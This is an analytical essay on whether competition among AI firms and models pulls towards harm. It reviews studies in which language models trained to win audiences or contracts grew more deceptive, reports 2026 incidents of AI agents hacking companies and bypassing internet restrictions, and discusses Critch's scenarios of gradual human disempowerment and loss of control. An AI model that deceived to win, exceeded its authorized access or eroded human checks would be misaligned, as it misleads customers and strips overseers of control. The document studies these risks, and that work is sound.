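Yudkowsky argued that corporations barely evolve, mainly because they copy their traits badly. Software doesn't have this problem, since anyone with the file of a trained AI system can make an identical copy. Gains from selection can therefore accumulate. Selection can also use far more information than bankruptcy provides. If customers choose between two messages for each of 1,000 products, their choices carry up to 1,000 bits.

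AI systems will not necessarily evolve towards anything harmful. Exact copies provide no variation, and Boudry and Friederich note that nobody has said where the variation would mainly come from. A new model is also trained again rather than copied from the last one, often with ideas from other companies, and old traits carry over only as far as the data and methods do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired during use, which would speed up its evolution. But exact copying also makes changes easy to reverse, because a developer can go back to a saved earlier version.

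### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model a market in which a harmful trait can spread even though every firm tries to maximize its profit. Each firm runs one machine, which turns electricity into output. The machine's software contains a number h. The first h units of output become new machines with the same software, and the rest become goods for people to consume. Production uses up the machine, so machines must replace themselves for the economy to keep its size. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets, but they can't change its software.

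Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, a machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and replacing a machine takes h = 1 unit of output. With 100 machines, each gets 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other, so total consumption is 100, the most this economy can sustain. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and produces 1 unit of output, which is just enough to replace it, so people consume nothing.

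To test whether an outcome is stable, Ely and Szentes imagine a small error in the software of a few machines and ask whether the altered machines multiply faster than the others. A machine with h = 1.1 that gets the usual electricity makes 1.1 copies each round. If one machine in a thousand starts with this alteration, half of all machines will have it after about 73 rounds, provided nothing else changes.

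#### Transparent and opaque machines

If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines with different values of h can sell at different prices. Suppose machines with h above 1 are worth nothing and all others are worth 1. At the efficient outcome, electricity also costs 1 per unit. A firm that runs the altered machine at normal power gets 0.9 units of consumption goods and 1.1 worthless machines, and pays 1 for electricity. It loses 0.1, so it does better to leave the machine off, and the alteration dies out.

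Transparency makes this result possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every machine sells for 1 regardless of its software, the efficient outcome is still an equilibrium, but firms are willing to run the altered machines, which take over. Nobody trades altered machines in equilibrium, so the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of these prices they would sell for.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, altered machines get as much electricity as the rest, and the efficient outcome is always unstable. In the only other equilibrium, machines make only machines.

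The main result concerns buyers who know something, but not everything. Before buying a machine, they see a signal equal to the number of machines its maker produced, plus a random error between −a and a. Normal machines make one copy each, so normal signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. An altered machine with h slightly above 1 gives itself away only when its signal exceeds 1 + a. Suppose buyers treat it as harshly as possible and scrap all its copies whenever that happens. If G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, the altered machine's growth factor is

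h × G(1 + a − h)

The growth factor equals 1 when h = 1. As h rises above 1, the extra copies increase the growth factor at a rate of 1, and the risk of detection reduces it at a rate of g(a), where g is the probability density of the error. Ely and Szentes assume that g is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the edge of its range. Errors close to the maximum are then so rare that a tiny alteration almost never produces an abnormal signal. The growth factor therefore rises above 1 for some small alteration, however accurate the signals are. Ely and Szentes conclude that without perfect transparency, the only stable equilibrium is the one with zero consumption.

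#### How much depends on the assumptions

This conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is instead equally likely, a machine with h = 1.01 produces an abnormal signal 5 per cent of the time. Its growth factor is then 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so the alteration dies out, as does any larger one.

Even with a continuous density, the takeover may be too slow to matter. If the density falls linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1, the most successful alteration grows by about 0.5 per cent per round and takes about 140 rounds to double its share. If the errors are ten times smaller, it grows by 0.005 per cent per round and takes about 14,000 rounds. The theorem has no time limit, so both markets count as equally unstable under it.

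The outcome with zero consumption is also fragile. Machines and electricity are both worth nothing in that outcome, so firms gain nothing by running the machines. If running a machine cost anything, or if electricity had any other use, firms would switch the machines off.

"Stable" here means only that no altered machine multiplies faster than the rest. With a third of a unit of electricity, a machine with h = 1 makes exactly one copy, like every other machine. If a few such machines appear, their share neither grows nor shrinks, so the mix of software drifts. The number of machines, however, recovers in this example. If a fire destroys half of the 300 machines and the rest share all the electricity, the number rises from 150 to 240 and then to 282.

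The model is still a partial answer to Boudry and Friederich. Its buyers are intelligent and reject machines that look wrong, but a harmful trait can spread in steps too small for them to notice. The comparison isn't exact, because the machines install their own software in every new machine without anyone deciding that they should. A company that chooses which AI model to release has more control.

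### Language models that compete for an audience

Researchers can test whether customers reward a harmful trait. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over simulated audiences. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote competing sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers with short biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements for voters and social media posts for readers.

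The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or news article. A separate language model then checked new texts for deception and found it in these percentages of them:

| Type of deception | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading sales claims | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
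| Misleading sales claims | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Invented figures in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Invented figures in social media posts | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Deception rose in every row except the last. El and Zou call the figures in the last four rows disinformation, but their check tested only whether a text contained numbers missing from its source. It would catch a post that reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78, but it would miss a false claim that contained no number.

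Some of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 57 per cent after training on winners, but this was a change from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The rise for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is much harder to explain by chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deception by 5.7 per cent.

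Training also didn't always increase success and deception together. Llama's posts won about 52 or 53 per cent of contests against the untrained version's posts while containing fewer invented figures. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won barely more than half of their contests.

The results also depended on the choice of audience. El and Zou repeated the training with customers and voters described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims still rose, by 18 per cent on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

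#### One step or a pull?

All these changes followed a single pass through the training data, so they show which way the models moved, but not whether deception would level off or return to some level after a disturbance. The untrained model is also a weak comparison, because any further training can change what a model writes. A better comparison would be the same model trained on a randomly chosen pitch from each pair. If deception rose just as much in that model, the customers' choices would not be the cause.

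The rival pitches also came from the same model, so no competitor adapted to it. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead had two agents bid against each other for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and a client chose between them using only what they said. An agent then reviewed the contest and rewrote its own instructions. Deception increased in all six models tested, even without permission to deceive. For GPT-5, the share of turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and its win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent.

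Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that no rare alternative can spread against it. But the agents rewrote their instructions only once, and the study didn't test whether a few honest agents could spread among deceptive ones. The client also had no memory of past contracts, so a dishonest bidder couldn't lose its reputation.

Bargaining gives a similar result. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training negotiators to maximize their own gains made them more successful and more deceptive, although the training did not directly reward deception. When two trained negotiators faced each other, their combined outcome was worse.

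#### Can safeguards restore honesty?

El and Zou's instructions to be truthful did not prevent the rise in deception. Ying and colleagues went further and guided some agents towards honesty when they rewrote their instructions. Gemini then won every contract while making false claims in only about 40 per cent of its turns, so greater honesty didn't necessarily lose it business. But it made more than five false claims per session, more than agents without that guidance.

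Training can reduce lying more directly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one form of honesty training cut the rate of lying by 11 percentage points, to 40 per cent. Another left the rate about the same and made some lies more successful. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) instead proposes that marketplaces penalize dishonest agents through their reputations, since a marketplace controls the incentives it offers but not the models that trade there.

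Researchers could test whether competition pulls models back towards deception by training a model to be honest and then letting it compete for several more rounds. If lying returned to its earlier rate, and did so faster than in a model trained on randomly chosen winners, that would be good evidence that it does. If the rate stayed low, one round of honesty training might be enough. Neither El and Zou nor Ying and colleagues tried this.

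### The pauses and policy changes of 2026

Several AI companies slowed down or changed their own rules in 2026. Each change disturbed the industry's pace, and checking whether the pace recovered requires a way to measure it. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. In a September 2026 data insight, it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An observer could set a target of 12 to 16 points a year and count the industry as recovered if growth returns to that range within twelve months.

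A short pause hardly shows on this measure. If every laboratory stopped for two weeks, the best score would fall only about half a point behind. Epoch's figures for a single model, OpenAI's o1, have differed by nearly as much (0.4 points) between editions. One company's training runs and release dates are better evidence for short pauses.

A company that resumes its old pace doesn't make up the lost ground. To catch up, it has to go faster than before for a while, which would be stronger evidence that pressure from rivals is driving its pace.

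#### Anthropic's scaling policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing more dangerous models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the terms of the test, the old pledge pushed the company off the course set by competition, and the rewrite looks like a return to that course.

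This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure among the 2026 cases, because the new rule makes restraint depend on how close the rivals are. But a change in a rule counts as a return to an earlier pace only if Anthropic developed models more slowly under the pledge and faster after dropping it. The company still slowed down later in the year. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

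#### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

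OpenAI therefore returned to training and releasing models within weeks. But it ended the pause itself, so its return resembles the price of bread falling once floodwater has left the road to the mill. A laboratory without rivals would probably have resumed as well. To see the effect of competition, we would need to know whether OpenAI resumed sooner than it would have without rivals, for example before meeting a safety standard it had set in advance.

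Some of Anthropic's training was also on hold at the time, so it did not move ahead at full speed. It had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during tests. Each company may therefore have slowed down because of similar accidents, regardless of what the other was doing.

#### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused all other training in which its most capable models use tools. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within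 what it was authorized to do.

Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. Neither launch shows much about how rivals respond to a pause, because companies prepare such models for months.

OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. On 7 October the pause was about two weeks old, too recent to judge whether OpenAI would return to its earlier pace. It will have returned if it trains and releases models as often as it did before July, and keeps doing so for a year. The shelved model needs a separate criterion. If OpenAI fixes the fault before releasing the model, it has remained cautious despite the delay. Releasing the model with the fault because a rival had taken its customers would be much better evidence of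 a pull towards less caution.

#### Why one case can't settle it

Companies can also copy each other's caution. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control its pace and committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. If each company does what most of the others do, the industry may have two attractors, like the shops that all open or all close on Sundays. Promises are weak evidence of this until keeping them requires a company to give something up.

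Competition was also far from the only influence on these decisions. Reuters reported that the US consumer protection agency was investigating the industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). A company might pause to satisfy investigators, then resume because the investigators lost interest or because its engineers fixed the problem.

Even a correct prediction about one pause would prove little, because the pause might have ended early without any rivals. A better test would compare many pauses, some at companies with a rival close behind and others at companies with a long lead. If competition shortens pauses, the companies with close rivals should resume sooner after similar accidents.

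The table applies the same four checks to each case.

| Case | Narrowing | Recovery after a push | Basin | Comparison process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks's argument | None specified, since the direction depends on what selectors reward | Untested | Unknown | Breeding meets the same conditions and can produce docile animals |
| Ely and Szentes | To zero consumption, under their assumptions about errors | No alteration outgrows the rest, but the mix of software can drift | Small alterations only | Transparent machines, for which the efficient outcome can be stable |
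| El and Zou | More deception in most cases, but no known end point | Untested | Two models, one pass of training | The untrained model, but no training on random winners |
| Ying and colleagues | More deception in all six models, but no known end point | Untested | One rewrite in 50 scenarios | The same agents before the rewrite |
| Anthropic's policy | Unmeasured | The pledge is gone, but its effect on pace is unknown | One company | None |
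| OpenAI's August pause | Unmeasured | Training resumed within weeks, when OpenAI chose | One short pause | None |
| OpenAI's September pause and shelved model | Unmeasured | Too early to tell | One company | None |

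## What the result changes for structural AI risk

Nobody has yet disturbed competition in AI strongly enough and watched it for long enough to see whether it returns to its old course. The claim that competition pulls the world towards a bad outcome therefore rests mainly on argument. Critch (2021) makes the argument closest to Flint's definition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories where humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause.

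### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process, in Critch's sense, tends to play out the same way no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may take the lead, and the group still arrives at the same place. Someone who wants one friend to skip the meal might find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that friend alone.

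His stories concern a "production web". In the first, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities then trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

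In the second story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. A fourth version, in which automated organizations make deals on their own behalf, ends the same way but much faster.

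Critch attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a control loop. A thermostat is a simple example, since it turns the heating on when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. Similarly, a company that keeps its human managers loses business to companies that don't, and the industry keeps automating. Critch notes that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's writing on structural risk pays little attention to such loops.

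### The claim as a test

We can test this claim by defining the system as the companies and their customers, banks and regulators, and the target set as every state in which people can no longer stop or redirect production. We then perturb the system by replacing some of the participants. If the claim is true, the system should still reach the target set.

Critch's four stories illustrate the prediction but are not evidence for it, because he wrote them all to end the same way. If humans had lost control of four real economies that had automated in different orders, that would be strong evidence.

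A test has to specify which company replaces which. If one company eager to automate replaces another, we should expect little to change. A more informative test would put in a company that insists on human managers and see whether it fails, gives in or survives. Recovery from other disturbances doesn't show that a system would recover from such a replacement. The trained pricing programs returned to their high prices after nearly every forced price cut, but lost most of their markup when the researchers gave them new partners.

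The test also needs a comparison process, because even a monopolist would buy software that halved its costs. Rivalry is to blame only if companies with close rivals give up more human control, or give it up sooner, than companies sheltered from competition that could buy the same software.

One commenter on Critch's post objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist such changes. Wide, lasting productivity gaps among manufacturers support this objection.

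### What competition leaves open

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the stories don't explain why the companies stop serving their owners. He argued that a company run by AI that is aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it tries to do what they want, would automate, trade and invest as fast as any other. Competition might force the company to produce and save a great deal, but it wouldn't determine what the owners eventually do with the proceeds. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board if oxygen were running out, or work as hard at securing oxygen as at building factories.

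Christiano and Critch therefore disagree about what the target set contains. Both expect competition to lead to heavy investment and rapid automation. Critch thinks it also leads to a future without people. Christiano thinks the target set is wider and includes futures in which people spend the proceeds on things they value as well as futures in which they don't. Competition doesn't determine which of these happens, just as it didn't determine the price within the 40p band in the bread market.

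Critch answered that owners give up control gradually. At first, the program that runs the company often checks its plans with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the program to check less, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the checks, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that such a program is a standard example of a misaligned system, because it keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants. On that reading, better alignment would prevent the disaster.

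The disagreement was partly about the word "alignment", which Critch treats as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding nearly perfect up to perfect. If we multiply 0.9999 by itself a million times, the answer is practically zero. This calculation assumes that small departures accumulate uncorrected. If each decision takes a company 0.01 per cent further from its owners' wishes, but a check by the board after each decision removes 1 per cent of the accumulated distance, the distance levels off at about 1 per cent, however many decisions the company makes. So the boards' checks matter more than the exact size of each error, and in Critch's story competition removes those checks.

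#### The cost of keeping human values

Christiano also argued that keeping human values is only a small competitive disadvantage. He cited Carl Shulman, who had argued that settlers who care about worthwhile lives could spread through space almost as fast as settlers who care only about spreading. Christiano estimated that if most people save 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, yours grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so your share falls by only 31 per cent.

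Critch agreed that the disadvantage of preserving human values is tiny in the long run but thought it would be large early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency develops too gradually to alarm anyone. The group gives its culture a lead, and the other culture then has to allow a similar group to grow. The model by Ely and Szentes supports part of this, because harmful alterations in the model spread in steps too small for buyers to notice.

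How much the early disadvantage matters depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size, and the group without human checks grows by 20 per cent a year. If checks reduce the other group's growth to 19 per cent, it still has 48 per cent of their combined size after ten years. If checks reduce its growth to 10 per cent, it has 30 per cent. Christiano's argument fits the first case and Critch's fits the second, so measuring how much checks slow growth would do more to settle the question than writing more scenarios.

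Christiano also asked why people who want only power would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch said that the easiest way to gain influence may be to copy or invest in the power-seekers, and that groups with simple, shared aims find it easier to cooperate. Christiano doubted the claim about cooperation, arguing that a US manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese manufacturers to raise total production would lose to one that sold them. His reply is convincing, but it doesn't answer the point about copying, because a careful company can adopt a rival's practices without cooperating with it.

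Shulman argued that a handful of governments are strong enough to force a slowdown. He said honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. He allowed that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other to human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. In a 2024 post quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and neither is based on a measurement of how strongly competition pulls towards these outcomes.

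### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, and at greater length in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to what citizens want. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most government revenue, many more governments could be in that position.

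This argument combines several forces that need different tests. The need for workers pushes society back when it treats people too badly. Removing that need would leave society to drift. Pressure to replace people with cheaper AI pushes society away from human control. Finally, companies that have grown rich through automation can use their money to change laws and public opinion, which lets them automate further. That could create a threshold beyond which people can't recover their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes both societal systems "drifting" away from human interests and an "effectively irreversible" loss, although ordinary drift can reverse by chance.

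Fixing one system may also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to citizens, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as shifting the burden of aligning the economy onto the state. Household incomes could therefore recover while citizens lose political influence, and a test that measured only incomes would not detect the loss.

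#### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the harm worse, although people also resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have bargained and gone on strike over AI. He expects stronger conflict if AI displaces large groups of skilled workers, who may be better at organizing.

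The criticism is a little unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which considers whether states, markets and culture could keep each other in check and explains why they might not. It also suggests that AI-powered surveillance could stop protests before they have any effect. The historical examples are also ambiguous. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so these episodes may show an industry recovering from a disturbance. The episodes would count against a strong pull if the protests had changed how far or how fast manufacturers mechanized.

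His point about regional differences is stronger. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread through them at different speeds and with different results. If those differences lasted, they would be evidence of several attractors. But *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that countries which limit AI to protect human influence may become poorer and weaker than those that don't. So whether the differences last depends on how strongly countries compete.

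*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the target is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be an improvement, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This is a good reason to define the target set as a loss of control that people can't reverse, which would exclude a board that delegates a decision but can take it back next year. The paper also guesses that the risks it discusses are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

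Alignment alone may not keep such decisions reversible. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. Solving the first only lets us attempt the second, in which we need an equilibrium where people keep effective control even though AI outcompetes them in essentially every domain. In the test's terms, someone has to replace the restoring force that human labour used to provide.

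### How much slack rivals have

Many arguments of this kind assume that competition leaves no room for anything else. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in an essay that perfect competition destroys every value that doesn't help a competitor win. In *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz accepts this as mathematics but concludes that real competition is imperfect, because the world still contains plenty of value.

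Perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, and full knowledge of the market. Price then equals the cost of making one more unit, and sellers have no slack, meaning no spare resources or freedom to do anything except what is most profitable right now. Real markets almost never meet all these conditions. According to Mowshowitz, the expectation of perfect competition itself causes much of the damage, because people who think they will lose by behaving decently stop doing so early.

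He adds that systems without slack tend to collapse. Their members stop maintaining buildings, defending useful norms and raising children, so the next unexpected threat destroys the system, and something less ruthless can then replace it. In modern economies, failing companies go bankrupt and better ones take over.

The survival of value so far doesn't show that competition will never destroy it. Mowshowitz himself expects many systems to move towards perfect competition if conditions stay the same, and he thinks shocks might cease in a technologically advanced and increasingly static future. His argument works best for the next few years, while technology and markets are still changing quickly.

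Competition can be even harsher than perfect competition when companies can't easily leave a market and may lose money for years in the hope of dominating it later. Mowshowitz calls this "super-perfect" competition, and his examples are ride-sharing and, at times, airlines. AI laboratories that borrow heavily in the hope of a future lead could have less slack than a firm under perfect competition, even though there are only a few of them. The number of companies in an industry is therefore a poor guide to how cautious each can be.

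### If there is one strong pull

Under a single strong pull, one laboratory's restraint doesn't last. Suppose a laboratory that spends £s million a year on safety causes expected damage of £400/s million, and courts make it pay for a quarter of that. Its total cost in millions is

s + 100/s

which is lowest when it spends £10 million. A more careful laboratory that spends £20 million has a total cost of £25 million, against its rivals' £20 million. It will probably lose ground or cut its spending. Shutting it down would achieve little, because its customers would go to the others.

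Suppose courts now make every laboratory pay for all the damage it causes. The cost becomes

s + 400/s

which is lowest at £20 million. A laboratory that goes back to spending £10 million has a total cost of £50 million, against its rivals' £40 million. The rivalry that used to make extra caution a disadvantage now does the same for carelessness. If a price war or a change of management cuts safety spending, competition tends to bring it back up.

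A strong pull can therefore be useful if rules can change its target. Critch says not all robust agent-agnostic processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find ways of regulating AI. He also mentions work showing that industries have sometimes competed to be safer. The airlines that competed for safety-conscious passengers could be an example.

Liability can't cover the worst harms, because no laboratory could pay for a catastrophe that killed most people. For those harms, the rules would have to require precautions beforehand, through licences or inspections. Companies also try to change the rules, and retargeting works only if they have much less influence over a rule than it has over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that most limits on AI will be stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it.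 Laboratories can also escape one country's rule by moving elsewhere, as in Critch's third story.

### If the target set is wide

If Christiano is right, or if rivals have as much slack as Mowshowitz thinks, work on individual companies is worthwhile. Suppose ten laboratories can each survive while spending between £5 million and £30 million a year on safety. If one raises its spending from £5 million to £30 million, it can sustain that level, and the average across the ten rises by £2.5 million. It could not sustain £60 million. Alignment research is especially valuable here because it makes control cheaper, so laboratories can do more with what they can afford to spend.

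The same slack lets careless laboratories survive. If the damage depends on the worst laboratory, raising average safety may hardly help. Suppose nine laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 1 per cent chance. The total risk is about 1.9 per cent. Eliminating the risk from the nine careful laboratories removes less than half of it, and bringing the careless one down to their level removes about as much. A minimum standard is therefore still useful, even when competition would not force careful laboratories to abandon their caution.

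Planning within these limits requires finding out where they are. The two-week pause of 2026 was too short to show how much delay a laboratory could withstand.

### If there are several attractors

When a system has several attractors, the size and timing of a push matter most. Suppose each of ten laboratories admits outside inspectors only if at least five of the others do, and none currently does. If four start together, each sees only three others admitting inspectors and soon stops. If six start together, each sees five others, so they continue and the remaining four follow. Persuading the same six one at a time, in six different years, would fail because each would stop before the next started. A laboratory can avoid going first by promising to admit inspectors if five others do.

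Similarly, in Critch's restaurant example, persuading the whole group to move can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. But the group is harder to move once it has ordered its food. In his stories, people realize what is happening only after the companies' facilities have become well defended and essential to daily life. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, a push large enough to change the outcome early on may have no effect after lock-in.

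*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that society could instead respond to these problems as they emerge, which seems harder for AI takeovers or coups because they may not be apparent in time. Waiting has advantages, because people will know more later and a rule adopted too early could itself lock in a poor technology. But waiting is safe only if the problem becomes visible before the threshold is crossed. In the model of the Amazon, the forest recovered from small losses as quickly as ever, even after the edge of its basin of attraction had moved much closer.

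*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures could show that human influence is shrinking. Finding the threshold would also require checking whether places that had automated more could still reverse it. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are easy to undo if they turn out to be unnecessary, such as requiring companies to keep staff who could run a vital service without AI.

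### If the industry drifts

Under drift, nothing undoes a laboratory's decision to be less careful. The same is true of a decision to be more careful, which may make drift seem reassuring. But drift isn't safe if there is an absorbing state, which is a state the system can't leave. Human extinction is one, and a permanent loss of control would be another.

Suppose there is a constant 1 per cent chance each year of an irreversible loss. The chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the chance of losing control in that time is

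1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

If the chance of disaster is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 39 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over a century. This calculation does not assume that anything pushes the world towards disaster. Halving the yearly chance would reduce the 50-year figure to 22 per cent.

The yearly chance may also grow. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), small disruptions can gradually weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If this weakening raised the yearly chance by a tenth of a percentage point each year, from 1 per cent in the first year to 5.9 per cent in the fiftieth, the total chance over the fifty years would be 83 per cent.

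Random movement can cause the loss even without a sudden accident. If human control starts five steps above the point of no return and moves up or down one step each year on a coin flip, it has a 48 per cent chance of reaching that point within 50 years. Starting ten steps above reduces the chance to 16 per cent. So if the industry drifts at random, it makes sense to build a wide safety margin as well as to prevent accidents, even when an accident in any given year is unlikely.

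In Critch's "flash war," an accident leads directly to an absorbing state. Two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and retaliates with full force. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Better detectors would make a false alarm less likely, and an agreement on ways to de-escalate would keep a false alarm from becoming a war. Critch uses the story to argue that a harmful event can be both an accident and the result of a structure, and that it would be a mistake to work only on preventing accidents or only on changing structures.

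When a loss can be reversed, preparing to recover from it can help as much as preventing it. Suppose again that people have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control, but that once they lose it they have a 10 per cent chance each year of regaining it. In the long run they are without control about 9 per cent of the time. If they had no chance of regaining it, they would eventually lose it permanently.
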